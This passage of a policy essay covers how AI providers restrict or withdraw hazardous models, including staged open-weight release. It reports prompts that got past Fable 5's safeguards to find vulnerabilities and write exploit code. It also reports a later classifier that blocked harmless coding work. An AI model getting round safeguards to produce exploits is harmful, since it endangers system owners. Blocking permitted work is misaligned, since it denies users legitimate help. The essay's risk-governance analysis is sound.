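| Removing a tool or fine-tuning | Switches the feature off, and may withdraw fine-tuned copies | Products that rely on the feature break |
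| Vetted access | Keeps risky features for approved users | Identity checks for some, loss of the features for everyone else |
| Suspension | Takes the model offline until the problem is fixed | All work on the model stops, perhaps without notice |
| Retirement | Withdraws the model for good | Customers have to rebuild and retest their products on another model |

The mildest adequate measure removes whatever took the model over the threshold. In the earlier invented case, a workspace for long jobs raised a model's score to 62, past the threshold of 60. Switching the workspace off would leave the score at 62, because customers could build a similar workspace on their own computers and connect the model to it.

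A provider can reliably withdraw only what users can't get elsewhere, such as fine-tuning of its own weights or the tokens its model generates. No model completed AISI's 20-hour network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a cap well below that might prevent similar attacks. Attackers could try to evade the cap by spreading the work over many accounts, and it would also stop legitimate long jobs.

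O'Brien and colleagues describe an imaginary company that raises its limit on prompts per hour, which makes agent scaffolds practical for the first time. Someone then uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. This exception works only because the company had approved those customers before the emergency.

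Withdrawing a model gets harder as more customers depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many products relied on either. Shutting down a widely used model could lead to deaths in some industries. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise providers to arrange substitutes in advance, contact safety-critical customers first, and avoid uptime guarantees in contracts that would pressure them to restore a dangerous model. They also worry that a cautious company will lose customers to a careless one. One remedy they suggest is for developers to pool such losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs.

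### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5, wherever they were. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users of both models. Fable 5 was available again on 1 July, after 19 days.

The reason bears on hazard, though it concerned the model's safeguards and not a new capability. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found prompts that got past the safeguards and led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models.

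Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models. But Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion. The government's letter contained no specifics, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), so most of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic.

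Before the government lifted the controls, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding work more often. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reported that one benchmark group's debugging score for Fable 5 fell from 86.2 to 25.9 after the model returned. The group blamed the new safeguards for sending too many tasks to the older Opus 4.8. Nobody has independently verified those figures.

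Anthropic kept data on customers' use of Fable 5 for 30 days to look for misuse spread over several requests. The Next Web (2026) reported that this monitoring overrode existing agreements to keep no data. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic let eligible customers return to zero retention while it prepared a system that stores the records in the customer's own cloud, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. So a provider may be able to reduce a safeguard's burden on customers after introducing it in a hurry.

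The suspension was much broader than the order required because Anthropic could not separate the users the order covered from everyone else. Mythos 5 came back sooner for a group of over 100 US companies and federal agencies, which the government could approve by name. A provider that already knows who its users are has more choices in an emergency, although collecting that information burdens those users.

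Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify a recall, and that the same standard applied to everyone would halt new releases across the industry. It accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. It has since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft asks four questions:

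- How far does the jailbreak take a user beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone else obtain it?

Developers could ask the same questions about a new scaffold, which would help them choose between, say, a usage limit and a suspension.

### Astra's restricted access

OpenAI restricted Astra before anyone outside the company depended on it. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra and was pausing internal work on it that did not meet stricter security rules. When OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, it said that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber functions at first.

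The group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of its programme for vetted defenders, once it was confident in the model's calibration. No customer lost a working product, which could have happened if OpenAI had imposed the same limits after release.

Vetting can make a large difference to what a user gets. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported how often three earlier versions responded to requests for advanced cyber work, such as getting around a login:

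| Version | Share of requests it responded to |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| The version for Daybreak Blue | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95% |

Approval for Daybreak Blue barely helped with this kind of work. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers complain the limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. That disadvantage is real, and it grows as open models improve. Daybreak Red, the higher tier, addresses it for those who qualify. OpenAI has since opened GPT-6 Cyber to eligible customers of Amazon's cloud service through that tier.

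Neither case shows a developer raising the tier of a model it had already released. The government forced the Fable 5 suspension, and OpenAI rated Astra before launch. The cases show the drawbacks of the measures, but not whether a company would impose those measures on its own successful product after a bad test result.

### Open weights

O'Brien and colleagues call their restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open models, but they see a role for cloud companies because most large-scale AI services run on rented computing clusters. A cloud company could identify a harmful service built on an open model and shut it down. This might stop an operation running thousands of copies, but probably not a lone hacker, since the attacker Wei and colleagues imagined needed one chip for eight hours.

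The decision to publish a model's weights therefore has to account for capabilities the model may gain later, which is the main argument for staged release. In a staged release, the developer first offers the model as a hosted service, watches what people manage to do with it, and publishes the weights only if the results are reassuring.

At the slower of the two illustrative rates used earlier, a factor of 3 a year, a developer that publishes the weights at once needs a margin of 27 to cover three years. If it hosts the model for a year first and the forecast proves right, it still needs a margin of 9 for the remaining two years, so the model must start with the same margin of 27. But hosting lets the developer measure the first year's change instead of forecasting it. If that change is a factor of 10, the developer finds out while it can still withhold the weights.

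During the hosted stage, the provider only learns what people can do with a hosted model. If it doesn't allow fine-tuning, it has to test for itself what fine-tuning could add, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The delay also hurts people who need their own copy, such as those who can't send confidential data to a provider.

A common reply is that the developer should consider marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what is already available. If the best downloadable model scores 58 on a dangerous task and the new one scores 61, the release adds only three points. Once another developer publishes a model that also scores 61, the new release adds nothing on that task, so delaying it further would not make anyone safer.

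This is a good argument if the two models are comparable, including after fine-tuning and with the same tools. But, as Wallace and colleagues warned, it can justify a series of releases that nobody would have approved as a single step. If the best open model scores 50 and four developers each publish a model that scores three points higher than the one before, the last scores 62, past the threshold of 60. Each developer could truthfully claim to have added little. Comparing each release with a fixed baseline, as well as with the latest rival, would show the total increase.

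Open models also weaken the case for restricting hosted ones. O'Brien and colleagues expected some companies to hesitate to restrict a model if they thought open models would soon catch up. Even then, a restriction could give defenders time to prepare.

### Moving down a tier

A developer might lower a tier because the model was never as capable as its assessors thought. OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High as a precaution, without definitive evidence, and better tests could show that such a precaution was unnecessary. However, failures only make a capability less likely, even though one success can prove it.

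If a model fails n independent tries at a task, the highest success rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which makes p roughly 3/n. After 300 failures, the true rate could still be 1%, and an attacker with 50 tries would then have a 39% chance of at least one success. To bring that chance below 5%, assessors would need to see about 3,000 failures in a row. Even that result would cover only the tasks and enhancements they tried. A convincing case for a lower tier would have to include fine-tuning and the best current scaffolds, and outsiders should be able to repeat the tests.

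Better defences could also justify a lower tier, depending on how the developer defined the threshold. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. As those systems become harder to attack, an unchanged model could stop meeting that definition. OpenAI's High threshold in biology compares a model with the tools of 2021, so showing that similar help had become common wouldn't be enough to lower the tier.

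Defenders are already using AI to fix software on a large scale. The Vanguard USA, relaying other outlets, reports that GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox. It also reports that a $1.2 million search of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, covered 948 potential flaws. The software's owners have reportedly patched everything OpenAI found. But the number of flaws they fixed doesn't show how many remain, and a patch protects only those who install it. The developer would need to show that the model, even with its best enhancements, now fails against systems as hospitals and power companies actually run them.

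A better classifier may give customers most of what they want from a lower tier, but it doesn't justify lowering the tier. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company later rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, retrained it and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. This gave ordinary users more access to the model, but Anthropic continued to hold that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon.

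Developers gain commercially from a lower tier, so they should have to prove that a model belongs in one. O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" before a provider restores a model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure, ideally with outside testers involved. A similar rule would suit a decision to lower a model's tier. The provider could then restore hosted features one at a time and withdraw them again if the new evidence turned out to be wrong. It should publish the weights last, since it could not reverse that step.
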